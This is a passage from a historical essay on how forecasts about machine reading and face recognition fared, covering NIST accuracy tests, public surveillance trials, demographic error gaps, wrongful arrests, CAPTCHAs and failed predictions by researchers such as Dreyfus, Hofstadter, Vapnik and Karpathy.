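NIST has tested identification separately from verification, so its error rates for database searches cannot be used to extend the verification table. In NIST (2018), a search fails if it does not return the matching photograph when the database contains it. The best program failed in 5% of searches in the 2010 report, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

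Grother and colleagues measured the last step particularly cleanly by repeating the old test exactly, searching the same police photographs of 1.6 million people. The best program from October 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best from June 2018 failed in 0.23%. Progress had been slow in the three years before 2013, when the leading developer cut its misses by about 30% and most others cut theirs by about 10%. Then nearly the whole industry switched to convolutional networks, and at least 28 developers overtook the best program of 2013.

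These figures are for searches in which someone reviews the candidates. Programs did worse at the strict thresholds that a watchlist needs. With a threshold at which only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a face, the best 2018 program missed 1.6% of people when the database held 1.6 million people and 10.7% when it held 12 million.

Results at strict thresholds have improved a great deal since 2018. NIST's current ranking allows three false alarms per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a 0.15% miss rate for NEC at that limit. The 2018 limit was three times as strict, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the looser limit can hardly explain an improvement this large.

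By 2026 the differences between the leaders were small. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in every kind of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since 2025. The announcement gives no error rates, and a 40% cut to an already tiny error rate might amount to a few searches in 10,000. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports narrowing gaps between developers. In October NIST began requiring newcomers to reach a minimum verification score before entering the identification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

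### Airports and streets

None of these tests involved people walking past a camera, but suppliers were already selling face recognition for that purpose in 2001. That June, police in Tampa, Florida, connected software from Visionics to street cameras. Within weeks of the September attacks, Visionics published *Protecting Civilization from the Faces of Terror*, which proposed that airports scan passengers' faces and compare them with a watchlist. Congress passed laws that called for biometric checks at the border, and NIST's 2002 test was part of the response.

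The trials went badly. In 2002, Palm Beach airport tested its system on 15 employees who had volunteered to play suspects, and it recognised them in 455 of 958 attempts (47%). Glasses, movement and turned heads caused failures. At Logan airport in Boston, where two of the flights hijacked on 11 September 2001 had begun, two systems together detected volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times. Tampa's police dropped their system in August 2003, after two years without an arrest.

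The suppliers' forecast was therefore wrong about what they could deliver at the time. In the laboratory results available in 2002, the best programs missed a fifth of true pairs in indoor visa photographs, and performance fell by about half outdoors. Anyone who had read NIST's report would have expected roughly what Boston found.

Germany's federal criminal police ran a more careful trial at Mainz railway station from October 2006 to January 2007, with 200 commuters as volunteers. Three systems had to find them among about 23,000 people a day. The best recognised about 60% in daylight, but the rate fell to 10–20% in the dark. With a false alarm for 0.1% of passers-by, police would have had to deal with 23 false alarms a day at a single station, and they advised against using the technology. NIST announced better-than-human accuracy during the winter of the trial.

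The federal police repeated the experiment at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018 and reported recognising more than 80% of volunteers at a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, disputed how the police had combined the results of different systems.

London's Metropolitan Police has the longest record of using face recognition on ordinary streets. Two researchers from the University of Essex, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observed six trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of the system's 42 matches as correct. The police instead cited an error rate of about one in 1,000 faces scanned. These figures can both be true because nearly everyone who passes a camera is not on a watchlist, so even rare errors can outnumber correct matches.

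The police later replaced the software and raised the threshold. For the year to September 2025, the force reported that its cameras had scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. It said the alerts led to 962 arrests. The false alarm rate was about one per 300,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 in Mainz. The reported figures do not include how many wanted people the cameras missed.

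### Whose faces the programs confuse

Errors have never been spread evenly across demographic groups. NIST's 2002 test, the first to measure this, found that programs recognised men more easily than women and older people more easily than younger ones. In December 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published a much larger study of 189 programs and more than 18 million photographs. False reject rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, but false accept rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by a factor of 100. With good-quality photographs, false accept rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and higher for women than for men.

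A factor of 100 means that a program that wrongly accepts one pair of Polish men in 10,000 might wrongly accept one pair of Nigerian women in 100. But several programs from China had no raised false accept rate for East Asian faces, and a few of the most accurate programs had no measurable difference between groups in database searches. The differences therefore depend on how developers build and train their programs, and some developers have nearly removed them. They remain common, however. The National Physical Laboratory found a very large gap in British police software in 2025, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the differences persisted in NIST's September 2026 verification results. In London, eight of the ten people whom the cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black.

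A false match can put someone in jail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They had searched a state database with a dim still from the shop's security video, and his old driving-licence photograph was among the candidates. The search report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

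A search of this kind always returns candidates, even if the thief is not in the database, and a good program returns people who look very much like the thief, so a witness can easily agree with a false match. That June, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. NIST was then measuring failure rates of about 0.1% on mugshots, so the choice of photograph and the way police used the result mattered far more than the program's rank. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches.

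### Dating the milestones

| Material | Demonstration | Test parity | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed or cooperative photographs | 1967 with features marked by hand, 1973 automatically | 2006 with students, 2017 with forensic examiners, both on unfamiliar faces | from 2007, at passport gates |
| News and personal photographs | late 2000s | 2014 to 2015, on Labeled Faces in the Wild | from about 2011, with users confirming the suggestions |
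| People walking past a camera | 2002, with volunteers at airports | no shared test | early 2020s in London, with officers checking each alert |

Australia opened automatic passport gates in 2007. The gates compare a traveller, who stands still, with the photograph stored in the passport, and staff deal with anyone the gates reject. Facebook began suggesting names for people in users' photographs in 2010 and 2011. It could do this about three years before it reported near-human accuracy because users could ignore wrong suggestions. Banks had likewise used cheque readers well before programs matched people on a test. In September 2026, *Prove-it time for face biometrics providers as tech hits cross-sector mainstream* (Burt, 2026) described face recognition as mainstream in payments, building access, borders and policing.

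Face recognition took much longer than the "soon" Bledsoe predicted. The first fair test of his hope of recognizing thousands of people was NIST's 2002 evaluation, 39 years after his proposal. The best program ranked the right person first in 73% of searches among 37,437 people, using photographs posed about as cooperatively as the ones he had in mind. His larger dream, which the Navy had also forecast in 1958, was first demonstrated in public in October 2024, when two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected camera glasses to a face search engine and used them to look up the names of strangers on the Boston subway.

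## Why early researchers underestimated the difficulty

In 1963 Bledsoe hoped to go "soon" from ten faces to thousands, but no one fairly tested a program on thousands until 39 years later. Forecasters who missed by this much usually knew the machines well. Most had watched a machine do some version of the task, and several had built the machine, but they underestimated how much work remained.

### From typed pages to any page

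Predictions about machine reading became less optimistic between 1957 and 1963. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler, a linguist working on machine translation, said that in about two years there would be a device that could "at one glance read a whole page". In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, reported that the best estimates he knew of were that a reliable and versatile print reader would take five years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typing, for the foreseeable future.

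In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these forecasts. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had recruited him to assess the AI research that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were leading there. Dreyfus found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had all succeeded early, on simple tasks or with poor results on hard ones, and then seen diminishing returns. He wrote that pattern recognition had no easy early successes, but that forecasts of a machine that could read print had still run far ahead of the results.

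Two of the field's leading figures defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon. A 1982 article in Fortune magazine later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the article in a review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

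The tree is an unfair comparison for reading machines, because a cheque reader and a page reader have a good deal in common. But restricting the input can remove a step altogether, as well as making the others easier. A typewriter gives every character the same width, so a machine that reads typing hardly has to work out where one letter ends and the next begins. This is the central problem in reading cursive writing, and the one described by Sayre's paradox. The success of a machine that reads typing therefore doesn't show how hard it will be to build one that reads cursive.

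IBM's reader for Social Security wage reports shows how much a restricted test can leave out. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, a history of the field's test data by a former IBM researcher, gives results for the last quarter of 1965. The machine recognised 16 million of 33 million lines, on 1.3 million pages. It rejected one or more characters in another 4 million lines. Another 12 million, about three-quarters of the lines it failed to read, were on pages it rejected whole. Nagy doesn't give the reasons for rejecting a page, and some pages may have had too many illegible characters. Still, a laboratory test on separate characters has no pages to reject. In one such test in 1962, Ray Bonner's program misread 2 and rejected 14 of 27,519 different character images.

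The National Bureau of Standards anticipated this problem in 1957, when it warned that paper handling would need extensive engineering if material arrived in varied formats from sources over which there was "no administrative control". Several million American employers fit that description well.

### Dreyfus and his critics

The recognition programs of the early 1960s mostly worked from lists of features, such as strokes and enclosed areas. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written in 1960 that a machine could get an adequate list only from a human programmer. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic, because it assumed that an adequate list existed. He had four objections:

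- People recognise a letter that is skewed, broken or smudged, and they see that it is skewed or broken while they recognise it. They ignore the damage as inessential, without first cleaning up the image.
- Each new category that resembles the old ones requires more features to tell them apart, and a search through the list eventually becomes unmanageable.
- Features can depend on one another. A person's eyes may be unrecognisable through a slit, and their expression may bring out a curve of the nose that nobody would notice on another face.
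- Members of a category may have no feature in common. Dreyfus took this from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that relatives can resemble one another in build, eye colour or walk without sharing any single trait.

He then sorted intelligent activities by whether he thought a digital computer could do them. A computer could read a typed page by searching for the features that define each letter. In his table, the entry for the kind of program that could recognise varied and distorted patterns is "None". He thought significant progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and the only existing example was the human brain. He also thought research was already close to the limit, writing that "the boundary is near".

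Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert replied in detail in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn. Papert also argued that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, as if there were no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if a task was beyond the machines of the time, Papert wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do it.

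Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged a game between him and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he was describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't defend the claim about the boundary. If programs could improve from hopeless to competent within about two years, the performance of existing programs was poor evidence of where the limit lay.

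The history of reading machines supports Dreyfus on timing, although Papert denied that AI was stagnating and argued that outsiders mistake a turn to specialised technical problems for a standstill. A versatile print reader for offices arrived only in the late 1980s, most researchers on cursive writing had given up by about 1965, and programs that could recognise faces in ordinary photographs took until the 2010s. Dreyfus was also right to distrust lists of features, since systems with hand-coded rules did worse than the rest in NIST's 1992 test.

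Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. The Bell Labs network that learned to read varied and distorted ZIP codes in 1989 ran on an ordinary workstation. *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski's (2024) lecture slides on Dreyfus's paper, lists pattern recognition, translation and game playing as areas in which neural networks now outperform people.

Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by reading "digital computer" as a digital computer programmed with 1960s techniques. On that reading, he finds the critique largely correct "for roughly the right reasons", and he thinks the few AI researchers who replied often misrepresented it. Dreyfus's report supports this reading in places, but Dreyfus also wrote that the digital computer "by definition" lacks the human tolerance for ambiguity, which is a claim about the machine itself rather than about 1960s programs.

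Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful on the same point. In a 1961 discussion that both Dreyfus and Muehlhauser quote, he suggested that pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components had no easily described function and worked only in groups. This is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon added that an ordinary computer can imitate any machine that can be described exactly, though more slowly, which is how neural networks came to run on digital hardware. Dreyfus had found a real limit of one way of programming computers, but he wrongly concluded that it applied to computers in general.

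### What the last one per cent costs

A visitor to a laboratory sees a machine read characters, but a customer needs whole pages. If a machine reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads a page of *n* characters without a mistake is

$$P(\text{clean page}) = p^n$$

For a page of 2,000 characters and a book of 300 such pages, this gives:

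| Character accuracy | Expected errors per page | Chance of a clean page | Expected errors in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 6,000 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 14% | 600 |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 82% | 60 |
| 99.999% | 0.02 | 98% | 6 |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts errors by a factor of 20, while raising it from 99% to 99.99% cuts them by a factor of 100. If each halving of the errors takes about the same effort, the second step takes more work than the first, even though it adds less than one percentage point. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the accuracy figures would have expected the second step to take less work.

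Real errors cluster on certain pages instead of occurring independently, so somewhat more pages have no errors. In the Nevada tests, the worst fifth of the pages accounted for 50 to 60% of the errors in most samples. Suppose a program is 99.9% accurate overall and the worst fifth has 60% of its errors. Those pages then average six errors and the others one, and about 29% of pages are clean, compared with 14% if errors were independent. Somebody still has to proofread the other 71%, and usually has to look at every page to find them.

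Searching a database of faces has the same problem in a different form. If the person in a new photograph is not in the database, every comparison is a chance to make a false match, so the expected number of false matches is the size of the database times the false accept rate:

| People in the database | False matches per search at a false accept rate of 0.1% | False accept rate needed for one false match in 1,000 searches |
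|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

A program with a false accept rate of 0.1% would name a wrong person about once in 100 searches of Bledsoe's ten people, and would look almost perfect. With thousands of people, it would name at least one wrong person in most searches. NIST used the same rate for its headline results from 2002 to 2006. That rate would be tolerable for checking one traveller against one passport, but it would produce about 37 false matches per search of the 37,437-person database that NIST used in 2002.

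A developer can raise the threshold as the database grows, but then the program misses more of the people it should find. This happened in NIST's 2018 test when the database grew from 1.6 million people to 12 million.

### Fifty writers

In the late 1950s each laboratory tested its reading machine on characters it had collected itself. To compare the methods, W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits, and scanned the resulting 1,800 characters onto punched cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of AI benchmarks, reports that when the two men tried a method by Bledsoe and Iben Browning on this data, it recognised 19.6% of the characters, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported for hand-printed characters.

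Random guessing among 36 characters would have been right less than 3% of the time, so the method had learned something. But its published score was almost useless for predicting how it would do on other people's writing. Bledsoe responded by training it on 40 of the 50 writers and testing it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data. He later adapted this print-reading method for faces, so when he wrote "soon" he already knew how badly a result could carry over from one collection to another.

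Small tests are also imprecise even if the sample is fair. If a program's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent items typically varies by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 4.2 percentage points for a program that is 90% accurate and tested on 50 items. A program that gets 45 of 50 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 78% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval), a range that includes both programs too unreliable to use and programs good enough to sell. Even a score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Kanade's face program got 15 of 20 people right in 1973, which gives a range of about 51% to 91% by the same calculation.

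These ranges are still too narrow for handwriting, because characters by one writer resemble each other. Bledsoe's 360 test characters came from only ten people, so one untidy writer could shift the result by several points. Other collections were no broader. Nagy lists a Honeywell set of digits from nine writers, and a Stanford Research Institute set in which one person wrote 2,999 of the characters.

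Researchers could have known all this at the time. In *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), Highleyman calculated confidence intervals for published results. He also showed that, under fairly general assumptions, an experimenter with a fixed number of samples should use at least as many for testing as for designing the machine. Under that rule, his own 1,800 characters would have provided at most 25 examples of each letter for design.

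He called his collection a temporary and incomplete standard, and offered a copy to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. By August 1967 more than 50 people had asked for one. That month Nagy, then on a committee of the engineers' institute IEEE, reported a consensus that proper shared data was "long overdue". The committee first advertised such data in January 1972, and had sold 60 sets by June 1973.

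### A stricter standard than the typist's

In 1961, customers demanded that reading machines make no more than one error in 100,000 characters, though their own staff made about one in every 1,000 characters they punched and one in every 500 they typed. On a 2,000-character page, a typist would make about four errors, while the machine was allowed one in every 50 pages.

Researchers often had a much easier target in mind than meeting customers' needs. Selfridge and Neisser's human error rate of about 3% came from people looking at single hand-printed characters. A laboratory could match it and still make 3,000 times as many errors as customers would accept. People also do better than 3% when they can see the rest of the word, so a machine that matched the figure would still read worse than people normally do.

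Customers had a reason to demand no more than one error in 100,000 characters. Offices that cared about accuracy had a second operator key the same cards again, on a machine that stopped whenever the two versions differed. If each operator makes one error in 1,000 characters, independently of the other, both go wrong on the same character only once in a million. In practice both would tend to stumble over the same illegible entries, so the real rate was worse, but one in 100,000 was still not an absurd demand for a system meant to replace both operators and the check. By that standard, a researcher who thought the job was done once the machine matched a single operator was accepting 100 times too many errors.

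It was also a demand that hardly anyone could test. A machine that makes no errors in *n* characters probably has an error rate below 3/*n*, so it has to read about 300,000 characters without a mistake to support a claim that its error rate is below one in 100,000. A perfect score on all of Highleyman's characters would have supported a claim of an error rate below about one in 600.

### When the money and the researchers leave

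A five-year forecast assumes that people will spend those years working on the problem. McCarthy complained in 1980 that government agencies had declared victory over machine reading in the early 1960s and left it to industry. Minutes that Nagy kept from the IEEE's pattern recognition committee suggest that academic interest also moved on. At the committee's first workshop, in October 1966, about a third of the talks were about reading documents. In November 1969 the committee decided that its next workshop should have no session on character recognition and focus mostly on future methods. Someone objected that this would leave out most of the engineers working in pattern recognition.

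Companies kept working on the problem, and Nagy counts more than 50 of them in the United States after 1960. But they improved machines for their existing customers, who could control the paper they used. They also kept much of their material to themselves. In 1968, for example, Recognition Equipment had a large collection of printed characters and was reluctant to release it to anyone but researchers.

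This happened again in the 1990s, after software that could read clean print had become common. In 1997 NIST and the US Defense Department planned a test on 68,000 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to measure how well programs could recognise a document's structure, such as titles and tables, as well as its letters. They also wanted to learn which practical applications the technology could handle immediately, within a year and within five years. NIST cancelled the project in 1998, partly because, it said, an organised research community for character recognition "no longer exists" and only a few vendors remained in a shrinking market. It also concluded that existing programs could not readily detect document structure, so the research community had broken up before the problem was solved.

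Disappointment can also drive funders away. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, many agencies in the mid-1980s hesitated to fund AI research because its results had often fallen short of what researchers promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, got money for speech recognition research by having the agency now called NIST create shared test data and judging every group by its score. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in the chapter, thought this worked because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

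The number of years lost to lack of money is hard to estimate. Japan is a partial comparison, since its trade ministry funded pattern recognition throughout the 1970s, when McCarthy thought American agencies were neglecting it. Yet the handwriting reader that Hitachi built with the ministry's help required people to follow penmanship rules. Steady funding did not produce a machine for unrestricted handwriting in that decade, so McCarthy's explanation can account for only part of the delay.

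## When insiders underestimated what was coming

Insiders also underestimated progress. Several named a limit that machines later passed, in one case within two years, though they knew the programs of their day as well as the optimists did.

### What is the letter "a"?

In 1982 the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth described Metafont, a program that draws letters from adjustable numbers, such as the width of a serif. He asked in passing whether anybody really needed a typeface a quarter of the way between Baskerville and Helvetica.

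The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought this question assumed too much, because a program that could blend any two typefaces would need a single set of adjustable numbers that covered them all. His *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982) printed 56 capital A's from a catalogue to show how little they had in common. The A in a typeface called Stop seems to be neither open at the bottom nor closed at the top, though people tend to say that every A is both. Hofstadter claimed that no recipe could produce every possible A and nothing but A's. He compared this with Gödel's theorem, which implies that no consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, though he called the comparison a metaphor and not a proof.

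Hofstadter's argument included a testable claim about how hard it is to recognize letters. He imagined a program that prints every possible pattern of dots and so, eventually, every A. He thought it would be "very hard" to write a second program that kept all the A's and threw out the K's, frogs and grandmothers. Elsewhere he went further. He used to say that the central problem of AI was the question "What is the letter 'a'?", and in a 1985 book he wrote that a program as flexible with letterforms as people are would need full-scale artificial intelligence. Other researchers called such tasks "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would require solving all the rest. *Letter Spirit* (Hofstadter and McGraw, 1993) still treated the essence of the "a" as one form of a fundamental question about how concepts work. It noted that AI had produced a lot of work on character recognition but little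 on what makes an "a" an "a".

Hofstadter's second program is what engineers now call a classifier, and it turned out to be much easier to build than full-scale AI. In 2011 Yaroslav Bulatov released a test made of the letters A to J in many typefaces, some very odd. An early attempt got 89% right, and later networks got about 97%. The letters in the 18th-century manuscripts that general-purpose models transcribed in 2025 vary at least as much.

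Rejecting images that weren't characters, such as frogs, was harder. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated pictures that look like static to a person, and a network trained on MNIST labelled them as digits with more than 99% confidence. Letters presented in unusual ways also caused trouble. In 2024 Fengqing Jiang and colleagues drew single letters and digits out of keyboard characters, and GPT-4, given the drawings as text, named only about a quarter of them. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a person would see the drawings as pictures rather than strings of symbols.

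Blending typefaces also became possible. According to the blog post *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022), neural networks can do it by using millions or billions of parameters, adjustable numbers that no human designer has to understand. The post describes the effect of going from 30 parameters to a billion as hard to foresee.

Hofstadter's strict claim about all possible A's may still be true. But he applied it to every finite entity, living or not, so it also covers people, who read perfectly well. To read, it's enough to recognize nearly all the A's you meet, which doesn't require a complete recipe. Zender (2026) wrote in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, the editorial introducing a reprint of the essay, that many would say we still don't know exactly what defines an A. That is probably right, but machines learned to read A's anyway. Hofstadter said in a 2023 interview that neural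 networks' progress had shaken some of his core beliefs.

### Two dinners at Bell Labs

Larry Jackel headed the Bell Labs department that built the ZIP code reader, and Vladimir Vapnik was a member. Vapnik preferred the support vector machine, which separates two categories by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Unlike neural networks, it came with a mathematical theory of how well it should do on new examples. In *Data Mining History*, their colleague Isabelle Guyon (2016) remembers the group as stimulating and competitive.

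On 14 March 1995 the two men signed two bets, each for "one fancy dinner". LeCun signed as witness.

- Jackel bet that by 14 March 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks trained on large databases were "not so bad". The paper defined understanding as having clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet against this, with the proviso that if he worked out the theory himself, he would still win.
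- Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 "no one in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that somebody would.

They were working from the same evidence. *Comparison of learning algorithms for handwritten digit recognition* (1995), which they wrote with ten others, tested their favoured methods on the same digits.

Jackel lost the bet about theory. The best evidence for his side is a 1998 result by the mathematician Peter Bartlett, who proved a bound on a network's error that depends on the size of its weights rather than their number. But bounds of this kind were far too loose to predict the error rate of a real network. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could memorise tens of thousands of photographs with randomly assigned labels, and that the same networks did well on new photographs when trained with correct labels.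 In the usual theory, networks performed well because their capacity to memorise was limited, so the theory could not account for this.

Vapnik lost the bet about whether neural networks would stay in use, though for years he seemed to be winning. Most machine learning researchers had dropped them by the late 1990s. In the 1998 Bell Labs paper, the best support vector machine and the best single network, both trained with distorted copies of the digits, each misread 0.8% of the MNIST test digits. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf got a support vector machine down to 0.56%.

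But one sane user was enough to beat him, and banks had been reading cheques with such networks since 1996. His former colleague Patrice Simard, another of the twelve authors, had moved to Microsoft. In December 2004, three months before the deadline, Simard and Kumar Chellapilla presented a paper in which convolutional networks essentially like those of 1995 broke the security tests of several large websites.

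Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the networks' training method, showed the signed paper in a 2012 online lecture and said both men had been wrong. He thought slow computers and small data sets had held networks back, not the lack of a theory.

### Tests that only people could pass

Around 2000, websites began asking visitors to type distorted text, to keep out programs that opened thousands of accounts for sending spam. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University named these tests CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Every site that used one was in effect assuming that no machine could read it. The Carnegie Mellon group did not expect the tests to work forever. They argued in 2003 that even a broken test would be useful, because whoever broke it would have solved a hard problem in AI.

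Simard and Chellapilla wrote that people should pass a CAPTCHA about 90% of the time, and a program no more than once in 10,000 tries, since a spammer's program can try again for almost nothing. By that standard, the sites' CAPTCHAs began failing almost at once.

| Year | Test | What programs achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | EZ-Gimpy, a single English word, used by Yahoo | 92% |
| 2003 | Gimpy, which asked for three words from a crowded picture | 33% |
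| 2004 | tests from several large websites | about 5% to 66% |
| 2005 | single distorted characters | as good as people or better |
| 2008 | Microsoft's test | more than 60% |
| 2011 | 15 websites' tests | 13 broken, but not Google's or reCAPTCHA |
| 2013 | the hardest reCAPTCHA text | 99.8% |

The 2005 result, by Simard, Chellapilla and two colleagues, showed that programs had matched people at recognizing single characters. They compared people with programs under all the kinds of distortion and clutter then in common use, and told the programs roughly where each character was. From then on, a test could keep machines out only by making the characters hard to separate. Designers ran them together and drew lines through them, relying on the same difficulty that had made programs for reading cursive fail in the 1960s.

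That defence lasted about eight years. In December 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google, which by then owned reCAPTCHA, reported reading the test's hardest category with 99.8% accuracy. According to Josh Dzieza in The Verge, people got only 33% of the most distorted puzzles right in Google's comparison. Machines therefore passed people on whole tests by 2014 at the latest, about nine years after matching them on single characters. Google introduced a replacement in December 2014 and shut down the old version in 2018.

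The CAPTCHAs were better forecasts than the table suggests. Nobody promised that a particular test would last, and designers replaced the ones that failed. A broken test was still somewhat useful, because spammers needed time and programming effort to get past it. The mistake was assuming that distortion makes text much harder to read for programs than for people. By the end, distorting the letters further kept out more customers than programs.

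### Karpathy's ceiling and Karpathy's photograph

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, spent part of a weekend classifying 400 of them by hand, as he described in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). He got about 94% right, with a margin of error of a little over two points either way for a sample that size. The best program at the time, by Adam Coates and colleagues, got about 80%.

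Karpathy then predicted that it would be hard to go above 80%, though improvements up to about 85–90% might be possible, "depending on how wrong I am about the lack of training data". He had looked up the most similar training image for various test images, and concluded that 50,000 training images were too few to cover all the poses and angles in which a bird or a dog might appear.

Karpathy's forecast held for about 20 months, until Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams reported 90.5% in December 2012, just above the top of his range. In 2015 he added a note to the post saying that the prediction was "way off", since the best score was then 95%, and that he was impressed. In May 2019, *Solving CIFAR-10 with Pytorch and SKL* (Trencseni, 2019) described networks as achieving more than 99%. Karpathy had expected the best program's error rate to fall from 20% to between 10 and 15%, and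 it fell below 1%. The training set stayed the same size, although some of the highest scores came from networks that had first been trained on larger collections of other photographs.

In October 2012 Karpathy published a gloomier post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away* (Karpathy, 2012). It discusses a photograph of Barack Obama putting his toe on a scale while an aide, Marvin Nicholson, weighs himself in a locker room. To understand it, Karpathy wrote, a computer would have to know, among other things, that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, that pressing on a scale raises the reading, that Nicholson doesn't know Obama is doing it, and that the onlookers are smiling because they can guess how Nicholson will react. Karpathy suspected that a machine might need a body, and years of experience of the world, to interpret scenes as people do.

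The post gave no date, so it is hard to say how wrong it was. In March 2023, a little over ten years later, OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with a demonstration in which the model explained why a picture was funny. Some people would call ten years "really, really far away". Karpathy's reason for expecting a long wait held up less well, because GPT-4 had no body and had learned from text and images. The Obama photograph is no longer a clean test of a new model, because the post that made it famous explains the joke and has been online since 2012. Other writers have discussed the post since, including Eversberg in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (2024).

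By 2025 Karpathy had helped to found OpenAI and had run computer vision at Tesla. He was again more cautious than many of his colleagues, though both of his earlier misses had come from too much caution. In an interview that October, quoted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he put artificial general intelligence about a decade away. He said he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." Fortune (2025) reported his view that public demonstrations and benchmarks tend to reward narrow optimisation.

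### Why they were wrong

Karpathy's 2011 forecast shows most clearly what went wrong, because the post includes the figures he was looking at. Coates's program sorted small patches of the training photographs into clusters, then described each new photograph by which clusters its patches resembled. With 1,600 clusters it got 77% right, and with 4,000 it got 80%. Even if each further 2.5-fold increase had added another three points, which is generous because such gains usually shrink, reaching 90% would have taken about 85,000 clusters, and reaching 95% nearly 400,000. Given those numbers, it was reasonable to expect progress with that method to stall somewhere in the eighties, but researchers switched to a different one.

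The CAPTCHA designers also underestimated what was coming. They knew what the character-recognition programs of the day could do, and they made their tests just hard enough to defeat them.

Hofstadter and Vapnik made a different mistake, which was to argue from a missing explanation instead of extrapolating from a score. Hofstadter had noticed that nobody could say what all A's have in common, and Vapnik that nobody could say why large networks generalise. Both observations were correct and remained so for decades, but both men wrongly inferred that a machine built without such an explanation would not work well enough to be useful. Engineers don't need an explanation if they can measure the error rate on examples the machine has not seen, as Bell Labs had been doing with digits since 1989.

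Karpathy's list of everything in the Obama photograph was also misleading because writing down each fact a person uses makes it look as if somebody will have to supply each one separately. The same impression discouraged Dreyfus, who thought a program would need ever more features to tell similar patterns apart.

Some of these pessimists also favoured an alternative. Vapnik was betting against a rival to his own method, and Hofstadter was working on a program built around his theory of letters. That doesn't make their arguments worse, but their pessimism was the counterpart of the salesman's optimism that Stevens noticed in 1961.

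### When doubt was right

Many doubters were right, and some of them reasoned much like the insiders who were wrong. In 1991, Bell Labs researchers correctly doubted that machines would soon read script. They seem to have extrapolated from the slow progress of existing methods, as Karpathy did 20 years later. Oettinger's 1963 doubts about machines reading varied print remained justified for about 25 years, and Bledsoe's 1964 doubts about face recognition for even longer.

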